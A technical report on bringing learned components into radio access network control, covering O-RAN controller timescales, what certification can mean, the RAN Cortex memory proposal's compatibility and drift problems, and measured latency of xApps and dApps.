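# Adding learned components to radio access network control: timing, compatibility, fallback and certification

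## What does a radio access network control, and how fast?

A radio access network (RAN) consists of a mobile operator's base stations and the software that runs them. It connects phones by radio to the operator's core network, which authenticates subscribers and carries their traffic to the internet. The phones in a cell share the same radio spectrum, and the quality of each phone's link changes when its owner walks round a corner or a lorry passes. The base station must therefore keep deciding which phone transmits, on which frequencies, at what power and with how dense an encoding. Each decision is part of a control loop, which repeatedly measures the network, decides what to do and acts. One pass through a loop takes anywhere from a fraction of a millisecond to minutes.

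Most of these decisions today follow fixed rules that engineers wrote and tuned. Researchers and equipment makers are now trying learned components that replace or supplement these rules. A learned component is any module whose decisions come from training data or from stored past cases. The control loop it joins determines how quickly it must decide, what it can measure, and whether anyone other than the base station's maker can supply it.

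### One phone, one second

A person walking down a street is streaming video on a 5G phone. 5G divides time into slots of 1 ms or shorter, depending on the radio configuration. With 0.5 ms slots, a common choice, one second of the video spans 2,000 slots.

In each slot, the base station's scheduler picks which phones to serve and which frequencies each one gets, and the base station announces the choice in a short control message. According to ETSI (2025), the European institute that republishes the specifications of the mobile standards body 3GPP, the message contains at least the resources for the phone, the modulation and coding format, and information for retransmission. Uplink traffic works in much the same way, since the phone normally waits for a grant before it sends. The core network supplies some of the scheduler's inputs, including a profile for each stream of traffic with a priority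 level, a packet delay budget and a tolerable error rate.

3GPP lets the equipment maker decide how to choose which phones to serve. *EdgeRIC* (Ko, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) names two well-studied rules. Proportional-fair scheduling divides the rate *r* that a phone's link could carry now by the phone's recent average rate *R*, and serves the phone with the largest *r/R*. A phone close to the mast cannot monopolize the cell, because serving it raises its *R* and so lowers its ratio. Max-weight scheduling multiplies *r* by the amount of data waiting in the phone's queue, and serves the phone with the largest product. Either rule takes only a few arithmetic operations per phone, which matters because the whole decision has to fit inside a slot.

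The base station must also choose how densely to encode the phone's data, a step called link adaptation. Denser encoding carries more bits but is more likely to fail on a poor link. To inform this choice, the phone measures reference signals and reports a channel quality index. Under the 4G rule in iTecSpec's *7.2.3 Channel Quality Indicator (CQI) definition*, the phone reports the highest index from 1 to 15 at which a single block of data could get through without exceeding a set error probability, or 0 if even the lowest index fails. The older 3G rule, in 3GPP's *6A.2.1 CQI definition when the UE is not configured in MIMO mode*, sets that probability at 0.1. Losing one block in ten is acceptable because a retransmission uses few resources, while overly cautious encoding wastes capacity on every block. For channel reports that support high-reliability traffic, 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0* adds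 a 5G table with a target of one error in 100,000.

The phone's report is always slightly out of date by the time the base station uses it, and phones differ in how well they measure. Base stations commonly correct for both by adding an offset to their estimate of link quality. They raise the offset by a small step *u* after each block that arrives and lower it by a larger step *d* after each one that fails. If *p* is the fraction of blocks that fail, the offset settles when the steps up and down balance, at (1 − *p*)*u* = *pd*, so *p* = *u*/(*u* + *d*). Setting *d* to nine times *u* holds the failure rate near 10%.

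When a block fails, the phone sends back a negative acknowledgement and the base station transmits again. The second transmission can carry different redundant bits, which the phone can combine with what it received the first time. On connections that use it, a slower retransmission scheme one protocol layer up recovers data that is still missing. Power control is simpler. The base station sends the phone commands to adjust its transmit power, typically up when the received signal is below a target and down when it is above.

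By the end of the second, the walker may have reached the edge of the cell. The phone has been measuring neighbouring cells as well as its own, and under the usual rule the network orders a handover once a neighbour's signal has beaten the current cell's by a set margin for a set time. The margin and timer keep a phone on the boundary from switching back and forth between two cells. A handover decision can wait a few hundred milliseconds, but scheduling cannot. Ko and colleagues warn that a base station that overruns its fast radio deadlines can become so unstable that phones detach from it.

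### The units of a base station and the controllers above them

A modern base station divides this work among three units. The radio unit holds the antenna electronics and does the lowest layer of signal processing. The distributed unit does the rest of the fast radio processing and contains the scheduler. The central unit handles slower connection control. It sets up a phone's connection, encrypts its traffic and orders its handovers.

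Traditionally, one manufacturer supplied all of this as a closed product. In 2018, five operators (AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange) launched the O-RAN ALLIANCE to open it up. According to *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Hao Xu and colleagues, 2026), the alliance wanted operators to be able to mix suppliers, and a place in the network where outside developers could run control software.

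O-RAN defines two controllers, each called a RAN intelligent controller, or RIC. The non-real-time controller sits inside the operator's management system and runs applications called rApps, in loops longer than 1 s. The near-real-time controller runs applications called xApps, in loops on the order of 10 ms to 1 s, according to ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026).

This report refers to three interfaces, E2, A1 and O1. E2 carries measurements from the distributed and central units to the near-real-time controller, and control actions back to them. An xApp can use only the measurements and actions that the base station offers in its service model, the agreed format that lists them. A1 runs from the non-real-time controller to the near-real-time one and carries policies, background information and messages for managing trained models. O1 connects the management system to the near-real-time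 controller and to the central and distributed units, and carries configuration, fault reports and performance data.

Chih-Lin I and colleagues give an example that uses all three. An operator wants a base station with a large antenna array to save energy in quiet hours. An rApp uses a trained model to work out how far the array can shrink while still meeting the service target, and the non-real-time controller sends those limits over A1 as a policy. An xApp uses current radio measurements to choose an array configuration within the limits and requests it over E2. The distributed unit applies the change to the radio unit. Energy and quality figures then return over O1, so the operator can judge whether the saving was worth it or the model needs an update.

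O-RAN requires the base station to keep providing service if the near-real-time controller fails, though some optimisation may be lost. A1 policies are temporary, are not critical to traffic and are lost when the near-real-time controller restarts. However, a policy takes precedence over the standing configuration while it is in force, so a bad one can still do harm.

### Three timescales

*dApps* (Lacava, Bonati and colleagues, 2025) groups control decisions by the time available to make them. The division below combines that scheme with ETSI's loop times.

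| Loop period | Where the loop runs | Whose software | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 s | Non-real-time controller, management system | rApps | Policies, model training, long-term division of capacity among services |
| 10 ms to 1 s | Near-real-time controller | xApps | Load balancing, choice of handover target, choice of scheduling policy |
| Under 10 ms | Distributed and central units | The vendor's own; dApps as a proposal | Scheduling each slot, steering beams, retransmission; modulation in under 1 ms |

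Scheduling appears in two rows because setting the policy and applying it are separate steps. An xApp may change the policy, for instance by reserving more capacity for emergency services. The distributed unit then applies that policy slot by slot, using the radio and buffer information it has locally.

Loops at all three levels run at once. For stability, ETSI's architecture description requires the management system's loop to take significantly longer than the loop below it in any given use case. As in other control systems, a slow loop must measure the settled effect of its last correction before making another. Otherwise, the corrections accumulate and the network oscillates.

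Slot-level decisions stay inside the base station for two reasons. A round trip to an external controller can take longer than the scheduler has. Some algorithms also need raw radio samples, which stream at gigabits per second, and *dApp Architecture and Interfaces* (Polese, D'Oro and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sending them over E2 could add delays of several seconds.

Polese and colleagues propose the dApp, a small application that runs on the same hardware as the distributed or central unit and communicates with it through a new interface, E3. The idea dates from 2022, and Lacava and colleagues have built a prototype whose control loop averages under 450 microseconds. The dApp is still a proposal, and E3 would have to go through the working groups that write O-RAN's binding specifications. Polese and colleagues wrote for O-RAN's research group, with a disclaimer that the views are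 theirs and not the alliance's. ETSI's architecture includes control loops shorter than 10 ms, but it provides no standard host in which a third party could run one.

### Two meanings of "under 10 ms"

Because 10 ms marks the boundary, it turns up in two claims that people often run together.

A module inside an xApp has to answer within one period of the xApp's control loop, which is 10 ms at the fastest pace the near-real-time controller supports. In practice the module gets much less time. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of decision engines in network control, points out that collecting the network's state, communicating it, waiting for a decision, exerting control and observing the result must all fit within the same period. If measurements take 4 ms to reach the xApp and the command takes 3 ms to get back, the module has at most 3 ms, which it shares with the rest of the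 application. ETSI makes the timing depend on the use case, and in a slower xApp, such as one that rebalances load every half second, modules have plenty of time.

The other claim concerns loops shorter than 10 ms, which run in the base station, outside the two standardised controllers. Their deadline is usually one slot. A module that responds in 8 ms might be fast enough for a fast xApp if the rest of the loop took under 2 ms, but in a scheduler with 0.5 ms slots the same response would take sixteen slots. A response time under 10 ms is therefore not evidence that a component can schedule phones or adapt links slot by slot, however well it performs in an xApp. In either setting, an average response time also hides the slowest responses.

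### Who is involved, and what "certified" can mean

The operator owns the network, sets its targets and hears from subscribers when calls drop. Equipment vendors build the base stations and write most of the software inside them. Application developers, which include independent firms, university groups and some equipment vendors, write rApps and xApps. Analysys Mason (2026), a consultancy, concluded from a survey of operators that rApps are making more autonomous networks possible. Because rApps work at the slowest timescale, early progress would then be happening where operators have the most time to notice a wrong decision.

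Two bodies, 3GPP and the O-RAN ALLIANCE, write the interface specifications. 3GPP covers the radio interface between phone and base station, along with the links from the central unit to the distributed unit, between neighbouring base stations and to the core network. Any scheme that needs phones to send or interpret a new kind of message must go through 3GPP to work across manufacturers. The O-RAN ALLIANCE builds on the 3GPP specifications and adds A1, E2, O1 and the link between the distributed and radio units. It updates its specifications often. *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* covers about three months of work, so a developer who builds to one version may soon face a newer one.

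A seller who describes a component as certified could be referring to conformance, interoperability or end-to-end testing. Conformance means that the product follows the specification of an interface it uses. A conformance test of the energy-saving xApp above would check that its E2 messages contain the right fields and follow the right procedures. Interoperability means that particular products work together, such as this xApp on one supplier's controller with another supplier's distributed unit. End-to-end tests are run on assembled systems. O-RAN's Open Testing and Integration Centres do all three kinds of testing.

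Assurance of behaviour is the much larger claim that the component will make sound decisions in the operator's own network, including in conditions not tested in a laboratory. The energy-saving xApp could pass every interface test and still shrink the antenna array minutes before a football crowd leaves the stadium. Li and colleagues document the same gap for engines that interpret written requests, whose correctly formatted answers can exceed a shared quota or rest on contradictory observations. They also distinguish a base station's acknowledgement of a command from evidence that the command helped. An end-to-end test comes closer to providing that evidence, but only for the configurations and traffic tested.

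### Built in or added on

A learned component's behaviour is easier to assure when the equipment vendor builds it into its own base stations. The vendor can place the component next to the scheduler, give it internal measurements that no open interface exposes, and run it in every slot. It can also test the component on the exact hardware and against the exact rules that will take over if the component fails. Vendors have now begun live trials of such components. The operator deals with a single responsible supplier but gives up some control. Chih-Lin I and colleagues write that, in the older self-organising functions of mobile networks, the operator configured performance targets and the algorithm for meeting them typically ran inside the vendor's software.

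With third-party applications, an operator can choose the algorithm and update it without changing the base-station software, provided the base station exposes the measurements and actions the algorithm needs. Equipment from different vendors may expose different ones. Standard hosting doesn't support control loops faster than 10 ms, which rules out slot-level control, and no developer can test every combination of controller, base station and software release in the field. When the model, its host and the radio equipment come from three suppliers, each can plausibly blame the other two if service degrades. Chih-Lin I and colleagues add that the operator must then also verify the environment the model runs in and check which version is active after an update or a rollback.

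The most ambitious learned component on offer is the drop-in module, which sellers say needs no change to existing equipment, interfaces or control logic. Such a module can use only the measurements, actions and spare milliseconds that each network already provides.

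## What does a drop-in memory module promise, and what does it change?

*RAN Cortex* (Barros, 2025) proposes a drop-in module that gives network controllers a memory. The module stores past states of the network, and can also store the action that followed each state and its outcome. When an xApp or rApp needs to make a decision, the module finds the most similar past states and passes them to the app. The controller then decides from the current state and a handful of retrieved cases, which is called retrieval-augmented control.

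The proposal addresses a real weakness in xApps and rApps, which, according to Barros, work almost entirely from current measurements even though much of what happens in a mobile network recurs. Handovers fail at the same road junction every rush hour, industrial machinery interferes with the same cell, and a stadium fills and empties in much the same way at every match, but an application without memory cannot use earlier occurrences to handle the next one.

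### How RAN Cortex works

RAN Cortex has four parts. One of them, the context encoder, converts the network state *x* into a list of numbers *z* = *f*(*x*), called an embedding. The network state might include signal strength, the share of radio capacity in use, handover counts and the density of users. The encoder is itself a learned component, and it should give similar situations similar embeddings.

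The vector store keeps the embeddings of past states and can store with each one the action *a* that the controller took and the outcome *y*, such as throughput or delay. The recall engine compares the current embedding with the stored ones and returns the *k* most similar cases, which Barros writes as *R*(*x*). He suggests cosine similarity as one measure of similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*, *u*·*v*/(|*u*||*v*|), and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

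Finally, the policy interface delivers the retrieved cases to the application. Without the memory, the application's policy π turns the current state into an action:

*a* = π(*x*)

With the memory, it becomes:

*a* = π(*x*, *R*(*x*))

Suppose an xApp decides how many new connections a stadium cell should accept. Half an hour before kick-off, the cell is moderately busy, and π(*x*) would accept every new connection. The recall engine returns five earlier evenings on which the cell looked the same and then became overloaded. The xApp can then tighten its threshold before the crowd arrives, which is one of the uses Barros intends.

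### The claims and the evidence

Barros describes the module as backward-compatible. An operator can add it without changing E2 or the links that connect the distributed unit to the central and radio units. Existing applications, whether they run on rules, trained models or both, can use the retrieved cases without being rewritten or retrained. If the recall engine fails or exceeds its time limit, the application goes back to π(*x*).

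Barros projected the benefits of RAN Cortex and estimated its response time without a prototype, and he wrote that no public testbed had yet run it. He proposed to connect it to an open-source controller and compare applications with and without the memory on throughput, dropped calls and missed service targets. Timing claims without matching measurements are common in this field. Of the 139 bodies of work that Li and colleagues reviewed, 50 claimed that a decision engine fitted a control loop or time budget, but only four of those supported the claim with measurements of that loop or budget.

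No implementation of RAN Cortex appears to have followed, but other researchers have built controllers with comparable memories. The strongest evidence from real radio equipment comes from *SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026), which divides a cell's capacity among services with different needs. It records the network's state, the setting it applied and the performance that followed, and uses these records to predict what a new setting would do. The team ran it over the air with open-source base-station software and commercial 5G devices. It reduced violations of the services' latency limits by up to 86% compared with a fixed division of capacity, and by up to 50% compared with a controller trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

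SlicePlanner shows that a controller can make good use of stored cases on a real radio link, but it is a complete controller designed around its memory. It checks each proposed setting against explicit rules, measures the result and restores the previous setting if performance hasn't improved. The 86% figure is for the whole controller, so an operator can't use it to predict the effect of adding a memory to an existing application and changing nothing else.

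### An input that existing applications lack

Barros claims that the memory module is compatible with any policy that "supports conditioning on retrieved context", but many existing applications don't meet this condition.

An xApp might have the rule "refuse new connections when load exceeds 85%". This rule uses only the current load and has no input for five recalled evenings. If engineers leave the rule as it is, the recalled evenings have no effect. They can instead write a new rule, for example one that lowers the threshold to 70% when at least three of the five evenings ended in overload. The new rule may well be better, but someone has to choose the 70% and the three out of five, then test whether the cell refuses too many people on an ordinary evening.

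More generally, the memory is useful only if π(*x*, *R*(*x*)) sometimes differs from π(*x*). When it does, the network does something in that state that it did not do before, and the old test results don't cover it. Engineers could leave the xApp's code unchanged by putting the new logic in a separate component that adjusts the threshold from outside, but the cell would still refuse connections that it used to accept.

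Trained models raise a similar difficulty. A neural network has a fixed set of inputs, so adding recalled cases as an input requires new weights that determine how much they count. If those weights are zero, the network ignores the recalled cases. Useful weights normally come from training.

Language models are the main exception, because an engineer can add the recalled cases to the prompt. Li, Wu and Simeonidou (2026) did this on the slow loop in *Multi-Agentic AI for Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN*. Their system turns an operator's request, such as saving energy in quiet hours, into a combination of xApps that should not conflict with those already running. It stores each request with the policy it produced and how well that policy worked, and gives the language model similar successful examples when a new request arrives. In a simulated network with 14 xApps, the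 full system improved deployment accuracy by more than 70% over the baseline methods. Nobody retrained the model, so Barros's claim holds for applications of this kind. The claim is much weaker for rule-based applications, which he says predominate in real networks.

The interfaces also need some work. Barros places the memory with the non-real-time controller and suggests that xApps could reach it through an extension to A1, but he lists the query format among the things still to be defined. He also offers a vendor-specific connection, which avoids waiting for a standard but gives up some of the portability that makes a drop-in module attractive. RAN Cortex collects network states over O1, whereas an xApp sends its commands over E2, so somebody would probably have to add logging to the xApp or its controller to store the xApp's actions alongside those states.

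Barros calls the recalled cases advisory, and an advisory role is easier to accept than a controlling one. But he also allows the cases to trigger overrides of existing rules or to act as hard constraints on the action. In those modes, the memory is part of the control logic, and an operator should assess it as such.

### Records of the old policy's choices

Even an application designed to use recalled cases can make wrong inferences from them, because each record holds only the outcome of the action the controller took and not the outcome another action would have had in the same conditions.

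Suppose an existing rule raises transmit power only on evenings of heavy interference. Over 50 evenings, the store records 10 with the extra power, on which 4% of calls dropped, and 40 without it, on which 1% dropped. A policy based on comparing the two groups would wrongly treat extra power as quadrupling the drop rate, because the groups also differed in interference. Without the extra power, 6% of calls might have dropped on the 10 evenings of heavy interference. A good encoder avoids this comparison by retrieving only evenings with heavy interference. But the rule raised power on all of those, so the store has no record of heavy interference without extra power.

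Filling the gap requires trying other actions, because more data from the same rule won't help. SlicePlanner does this before it goes into operation, running controlled trials of different settings to fill its database. On a live network, such trials give some subscribers a setting that may be worse.

The problem is milder where software can check an outcome directly. *ORION* (Mayaleh, Bannour and Yellas, 2026) adds a memory to a planner that decides which data centres should host the parts of a network service. Each record stores whether a plan proved feasible, which depends on countable resources such as processor capacity and link bandwidth. In simulation, the memory raised the share of requests the planner admitted by 4.6 to 11.5 percentage points. It is harder to determine whether fewer calls would have dropped at another power level, because that depends on radio conditions and on how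 thousands of phones react.

Once a controller starts using its memory, its own decisions are added to that memory, and any bias in them can grow. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated network where one controller reduces radio bandwidth to save energy and another keeps delay within a limit. If retrieval favours past successes, the controllers see settings that met the delay limit but miss those that used slightly less bandwidth and exceeded it, although only the failures show how far bandwidth can be cut.

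To remedy this, the researchers add a bonus δ to the retrieval score of every failure. In one stored set, successes outweighed failures by 9.91 to 1. Their theory predicts that the ratio among retrieved cases falls to 9.91 × e^(−δ), so a bonus of ln 9.91, or about 2.29, should balance the two. For bonuses up to 1, the simulation matched the formula to within about 6% on average. But at a bonus of 3, the ratio was 1.60 instead of the predicted 0.49, because there were no more failures to retrieve. A scoring rule can't retrieve failures that have been deleted, so the researchers also reserve space in the store for failures.

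Compared with a memory that favours recent cases, Chergui and colleagues' design reduced the measured bias by a factor of 12.7 but improved control only slightly. The controllers' average distance from a fair compromise between energy and delay fell from 4.89 to 4.66, while controllers with no memory averaged 7.00. In this simulation, having a memory mattered much more for control than correcting its bias. The researchers used a fixed decision procedure in place of a language model, so they didn't test how a language model would respond to the same records.

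### A memory that changes after testing

Barros describes the memory as read-only during a decision, and an individual lookup does leave it unchanged. Between lookups, new cases stream in, either continuously or after events such as failed handovers. The formula π(*x*, *R*(*x*)) hides this, because *R* also depends on the contents of the store, *M*. A fuller version is:

*a* = π(*x*, *R*(*x*, *M*))

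A laboratory tests the module with the *M* it has that day. Three months later the software and the policy may be identical, but *M* is different and so are some of the decisions. Suppose the xApp takes a majority vote among five recalled cases, and for a certain state three favour keeping phones on the cell while two favour moving some to a neighbour. If a new case that favours moving them replaces one of the three, the vote becomes three to two for moving them, and the xApp does the opposite of what it did in the test. An operator that retests after each software release would not retest at this point, because no software has been released.

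Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how far such changes can go, though in language-model agents and not in radio controllers. One agent planned the path of a car. The researchers gave several copies the same model and the same 180 starting cases, and changed only the rule for adding new ones:

| Rule for adding cases | Successful plans | Cases at the end |
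|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 40.5% | 180 |
| Add everything | 32.5% | 2,125 |
| Add what a language model approves | 37.0% | 1,161 |
| Add what matches the known correct answer | 50.9% | 1,178 |

The agents tended to repeat what they found in similar cases, including mistakes. When the memory accepted everything, mistakes were stored and repeated in later tasks. With strict selection, this repetition helped, but the selection relied on correct answers that a network operator doesn't have. Selection by a language model gave mixed results. The driving agent did worse with it than with a memory that never grew, but the accuracy of an agent that answered questions about medical records rose from 16.9% to 31.4%. A radio policy that gives recalled cases little weight would presumably gain or lose less from them.

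Deleting a bad record may not undo its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty rule in an agent's memory shapes its actions, the agent stores records of those actions, and it derives the same rule from them again. The links the paper reports between older and newer rules are consistent with this cycle. In a radio network, one misleading case might lead an xApp to move phones off a cell too early for a month. An engineer who then deleted that case would still have a month of records in which early moves look like normal practice.

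An operator can avoid the drift by freezing the store and releasing new versions of it, as it would with software. The running memory then matches the tested one. But each new version needs its own tests, and the module stops learning between releases. This gives up much of one of RAN Cortex's main attractions, continual learning without retraining.

### A prompt answer from the wrong cell

Returning to π(*x*) protects the network when recall is late or absent, but not when recall arrives on time with a bad match. A small calculation shows how easily that can happen.

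This example leaves out the encoder and describes each cell by its load and its interference, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The current cell has load 0.4 and interference 0.2. The store contains two cases, one from a cell in nearly the same condition and one from a cell that was nearly full.

| Stored case | Load | Interference | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.05 |
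| Nearly full | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.000 | 0.45 |

Cosine similarity ranks the nearly full cell first, with a perfect score. Its two numbers are exactly double those of the current cell, so the two vectors point in the same direction, and cosine similarity does not depend on their length. If the stored action was to move phones to a neighbouring cell, the xApp may now move phones off a cell that is less than half full. The reverse case is more dangerous, because a nearly full cell can match a stored one at half its load, and the recalled action may be to accept more traffic.

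Barros also mentions the dot product *u*·*v* as a similarity measure, but it does worse on these raw numbers. The nearly full cell scores 0.40, while an exact copy of the current state would score only 0.20.

Engineers can easily fix this example by using straight-line distance or by adding a constant third number to every state. A trained encoder may also learn to keep busy and quiet cells apart. The safety of the match then depends on the encoder, which needs its own data, training and tests. Retraining it later may make new embeddings incomparable with old ones, in which case engineers would have to encode the stored states again. So "no retraining" applies to the application that receives the cases, but not necessarily to the module that finds them.

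A better encoder can't prevent some bad matches, because the measurements it receives don't distinguish the episodes, and a drop-in module can't obtain the missing detail itself. *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of RAN Cortex by name. At the level of an xApp, two past episodes can look identical but have different causes, such as a badly aimed beam and interference from another cell. In the paper's simulation, a base station with 64 antennas forms eight beams over 100 narrow frequency bands, which gives 800 signal-quality values at a time. A controller that received only summary figures, such as the average, raised the power whatever the cause. One that received all 800 values could identify the cause and correct the affected beams and bands, and it carried 8% to 17% more data over the same spectrum. The researchers treat that gain as an upper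 estimate because they did not model the limits of the hardware that would share the data.

Older research on reusing past cases in communications offers some safeguards. The radio controller in *Cognitive radio engine parametric optimization utilizing Taguchi analysis* reuses a past decision only if the old situation is similar enough to the new one, and otherwise searches for a new solution. Top-*k* retrieval has no such test, so it returns the most similar cases even when they match poorly. A similarity threshold would catch unfamiliar situations, but not the nearly full cell above, which scores a perfect 1. *Evaluating CBR Similarity Functions for BAM Switching in Networks* (2018), which covers choosing between bandwidth allocation schemes, adapts a retrieved solution to the current case before using it. With that step, the controller could scale down an action from a busier cell.

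SlicePlanner's check comes closest to catching the error. Before applying a setting, SlicePlanner cautiously estimates the throughput and delay that each service would get, and it rejects the setting if any service would miss its target. This checks the setting against the current cell, however similar the old case looked. Because the estimates come from the same store of past results, SlicePlanner also measures what happens after the change and can reverse it.

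### Precedents that engineers can inspect

The case for memory is strongest where events recur. Wang, Liu and colleagues also simulated ten weekly stadium events, in which the crowd always moved through the same stages but the pattern of interference varied. One controller started each event from default settings, while the other retrieved and started from the settings that had worked in the most similar past event. Over the first half-hour of each event, the second controller used the spectrum more efficiently, and its advantage grew over the early events before levelling off. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of memory, because a real operator could also save a good stadium configuration by hand. Still, *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a controller that reuses combinations of settings. When the researchers removed its memory, tail latency rose because the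 controller had to rediscover those combinations while the network was running.

RAN Cortex is also easier to debug than a policy that keeps everything it has learned in the weights of a neural network. After a bad decision, an engineer can list the five cases that the recall engine returned, with their dates, actions and outcomes, and may see that one came from a cell at twice the load. The list doesn't show how much each case influenced the decision, but it gives the engineer somewhere to start. Because the memory is separate from the policy, an operator can also switch it off and compare the results on the same traffic.

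The memory can provide these advantages without influencing live decisions. Barros describes a slower mode in which rApps query the store after the event, to evaluate policies or look for the cause of a fault. An engineer can then examine the recalled cases before anyone changes a setting, and a bad match wastes some of the engineer's time.

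## Can a learned component meet its deadline every time?

A live control loop can't wait for a late answer, because the base station must act whether or not the answer has arrived. Developers usually report a component's average response time, which is a poor guide to how often it will be late. If 99 responses take 1 ms and the hundredth takes 61 ms, the average is only 1.6 ms, but one loop in a hundred misses a 10 ms deadline. The operator needs an upper bound on response time, or at least the share of responses that miss the deadline.

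Even a small share of missed deadlines can mean many late decisions a day. An xApp at the fastest standard pace runs 100 loops a second. If 95% of them finish on time, 5 loops a second are late, or 432,000 a day. At 99.999%, about 86 a day are late. A component that decides in every 0.5 ms slot makes 172.8 million decisions a day, so at 99.999% it would be late 1,728 times a day.

A very low miss rate takes a long time to demonstrate. If a component meets its deadline in all *n* independent trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that it meets the deadline 99.999% of the time therefore requires about 300,000 consecutive loops without a miss, which takes 50 minutes at 100 loops a second. The test has to run longer than that, and under realistic load, because late responses tend to come in bursts when the machine is busy.

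### The budget as a sum

A loop is on time if all of its stages together take less than its period:

measurement + transport + encoding + inference + safety check + delivery < loop period

Encoding converts the measurements into the model's input format, and the safety check determines whether the proposed action is allowed. The model must run in the time left by the other five stages.

Delays on the E2 interface can use up the whole control period before a model starts. *Toward Native ISAC Support in O-RAN Architectures for 6G* (2026) timed a loop over E2 in which the base station reported sensing data every 10 ms. The reports took a median of 3.9 ms to arrive and the commands took 0.7 ms to return, which would leave a model 5.4 ms. But 6.6% of the reports took 10 ms or more to arrive, which would leave it no time.

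The average delays of the stages add up to the average delay of the whole loop, but their 99th-percentile delays can't be added in the same way. If each of the six stages exceeds its time allowance in 1% of loops, as many as 6% of loops may be late. By the same reasoning, to guarantee no more than one late loop in 100,000, engineers would have to ensure that each stage exceeds its allowance no more than once in 600,000 loops.

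*Energy-Latency Trade-offs in O-RAN with Distributed Baseband Processing and AI Inference* (2026) divides the inference stage into reading the inputs, computing, and writing the result, and estimates the computing time as the number of operations divided by the processor's speed. A quoted inference time may cover only the computing step. The safety check also takes time, and Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, list assurance that takes latency into account among the field's open challenges.

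In slower loops, too, speeding up the model often saves little time. *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025) timed every stage of an energy-saving loop with 256 to 8,192 simulated phones and found that computing the policy was never the bottleneck. Collecting measurements took most of the time with up to 1,024 phones, and carrying out the handovers took most of it beyond 2,048.

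### Measured loops

*Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a learned component inside a near-real-time controller. The component is an xApp that classifies the state of the network. It runs on FlexRIC, a lightweight open-source controller, connected to open-source base-station software. Inference took 1 to 5 microseconds with logistic regression, which is a weighted sum passed through a simple curve, and 10 to 25 microseconds with a small neural network. The whole service responded in under 4 ms. Both models met the 10 ms budget in more than 95% of projected loops.

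At 25 microseconds, the slower model uses 0.25% of the 10 ms, so a faster one would hardly reduce the number of late loops. Even if more than 95% of loops finish on time, hundreds of thousands a day could still be late. The researchers calculated this projected share for complete loops. They trained and evaluated the models on synthetic data and present the result as evidence that the xApp can run, not that it would classify a production network correctly. Running it on FlexRIC also helped, since FlexRIC's round trips are about ten times shorter than those of the reference O-RAN controller, according to *Profiling and Scheduling Complex O-RAN Applications Across the 5G Edge and Cloud* (2026). The same xApp could have much less time to spare on another controller.

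The best-known figure for timing inside the base station is the dApp loop's average of under 450 microseconds. Lacava and colleagues measured an average of about 400 microseconds in more than 200 six-minute experiments on a network emulator and an indoor radio testbed. Most of that time went on decoding and analysing the data. The analysis compared signal strengths with a fixed threshold, so the experiments show how fast the dApp framework is, but not how long a trained model would take in it.

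*LOLLA* (2026) fills that gap with a dApp that learned link adaptation by trial and error. Over 1,000 steps, its complete loop took a median of 355 microseconds with one phone and 361 with eight, against a slot of 500. Inference accounted for 111 and 116 microseconds, less than a third of the total. The researchers saved far more time than inference took by replacing network-style messages between the dApp and the software that ran the model with direct library calls. This cut the dApp's share of the loop from 623 to 272 microseconds with one phone.

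Larger models don't fit in a slot. In *Performance Characterization of dApps in Open Radio Access Networks* (2026), a dApp that used Xception, an image-recognition neural network, averaged 6.05 ms when it shared a software container with the base station and 7.31 ms in its own container. Both averages are under 10 ms but leave little room for a slow response.

EdgeRIC, a controller that runs beside the base-station software, comes closest to a result that covers every control loop. Ko and colleagues tested it on a fully loaded 10 MHz cell with 1 ms slots. The median message round trip took about 100 microseconds, even with about 100 physical and virtual phones, and a trained policy took less than 100 microseconds on average to compute. The whole sequence, from measurement to the allocation of radio capacity, stayed under 1 ms throughout the experiment. That result does not guarantee the limit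 will always hold, and the test ran on ordinary Ubuntu, an operating system without real-time guarantees.

A component can also avoid the slot deadline by deciding in advance. In *O-RACES*, a 2026 paper on scheduling for factory robots, Wagner and Wietfeld used a small neural network to forecast how much data each robot would need to send over the next 30 slots. The forecast took about 0.6 ms for 16 robots, longer than the cell's 0.5 ms slots. This did no harm because the base station requested a forecast only every 20 ms and used it to grant capacity before the robots asked.

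The robots were virtual, but each sent its sensor readings through a physical modem and a real radio link to a server that controlled its balance. Under ordinary scheduling, where a device first has to request capacity, the median delay was about 15 ms and the 99th percentile was 52 ms. With forecasts, the median was between 6.3 and 7.6 ms, and the 99th percentile stayed below 18 ms with 16 robots. With eight robots, 31.2% fell over during a one-minute run under ordinary scheduling, and none fell with forecasts. Reserving capacity on a fixed timetable worked almost as well, but with 16 robots it took as much as 100% of the cell's uplink capacity, compared with 72.5% when using forecasts.

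### Idle machines and live cells

Most of these results are medians or averages, and few show how long the slowest responses take on a busy machine. O'Shea, Pennybacker and Kharchenko (2026), in *Real-Time dApps for AI-RAN*, measured this by sending the same scheduling request to the same dApp function 20,000 times by each of several routes, allowing 100 microseconds for a reply. They ran the test on an otherwise idle computer, then again while the computer was running a live cell. The table gives the 99.9th percentile, the time that one response in a thousand exceeded.

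| Route to the dApp | Idle computer | Live cell |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call inside the base-station software | 0.29 µs | 5.22 µs |
| Memory shared with a separate process | 0.94 µs | 16.8 µs |
| SCTP, the message protocol that E2 uses | 15.6 µs | 181 µs |
| ZeroMQ, a common messaging library | 21.3 µs | 787 µs |

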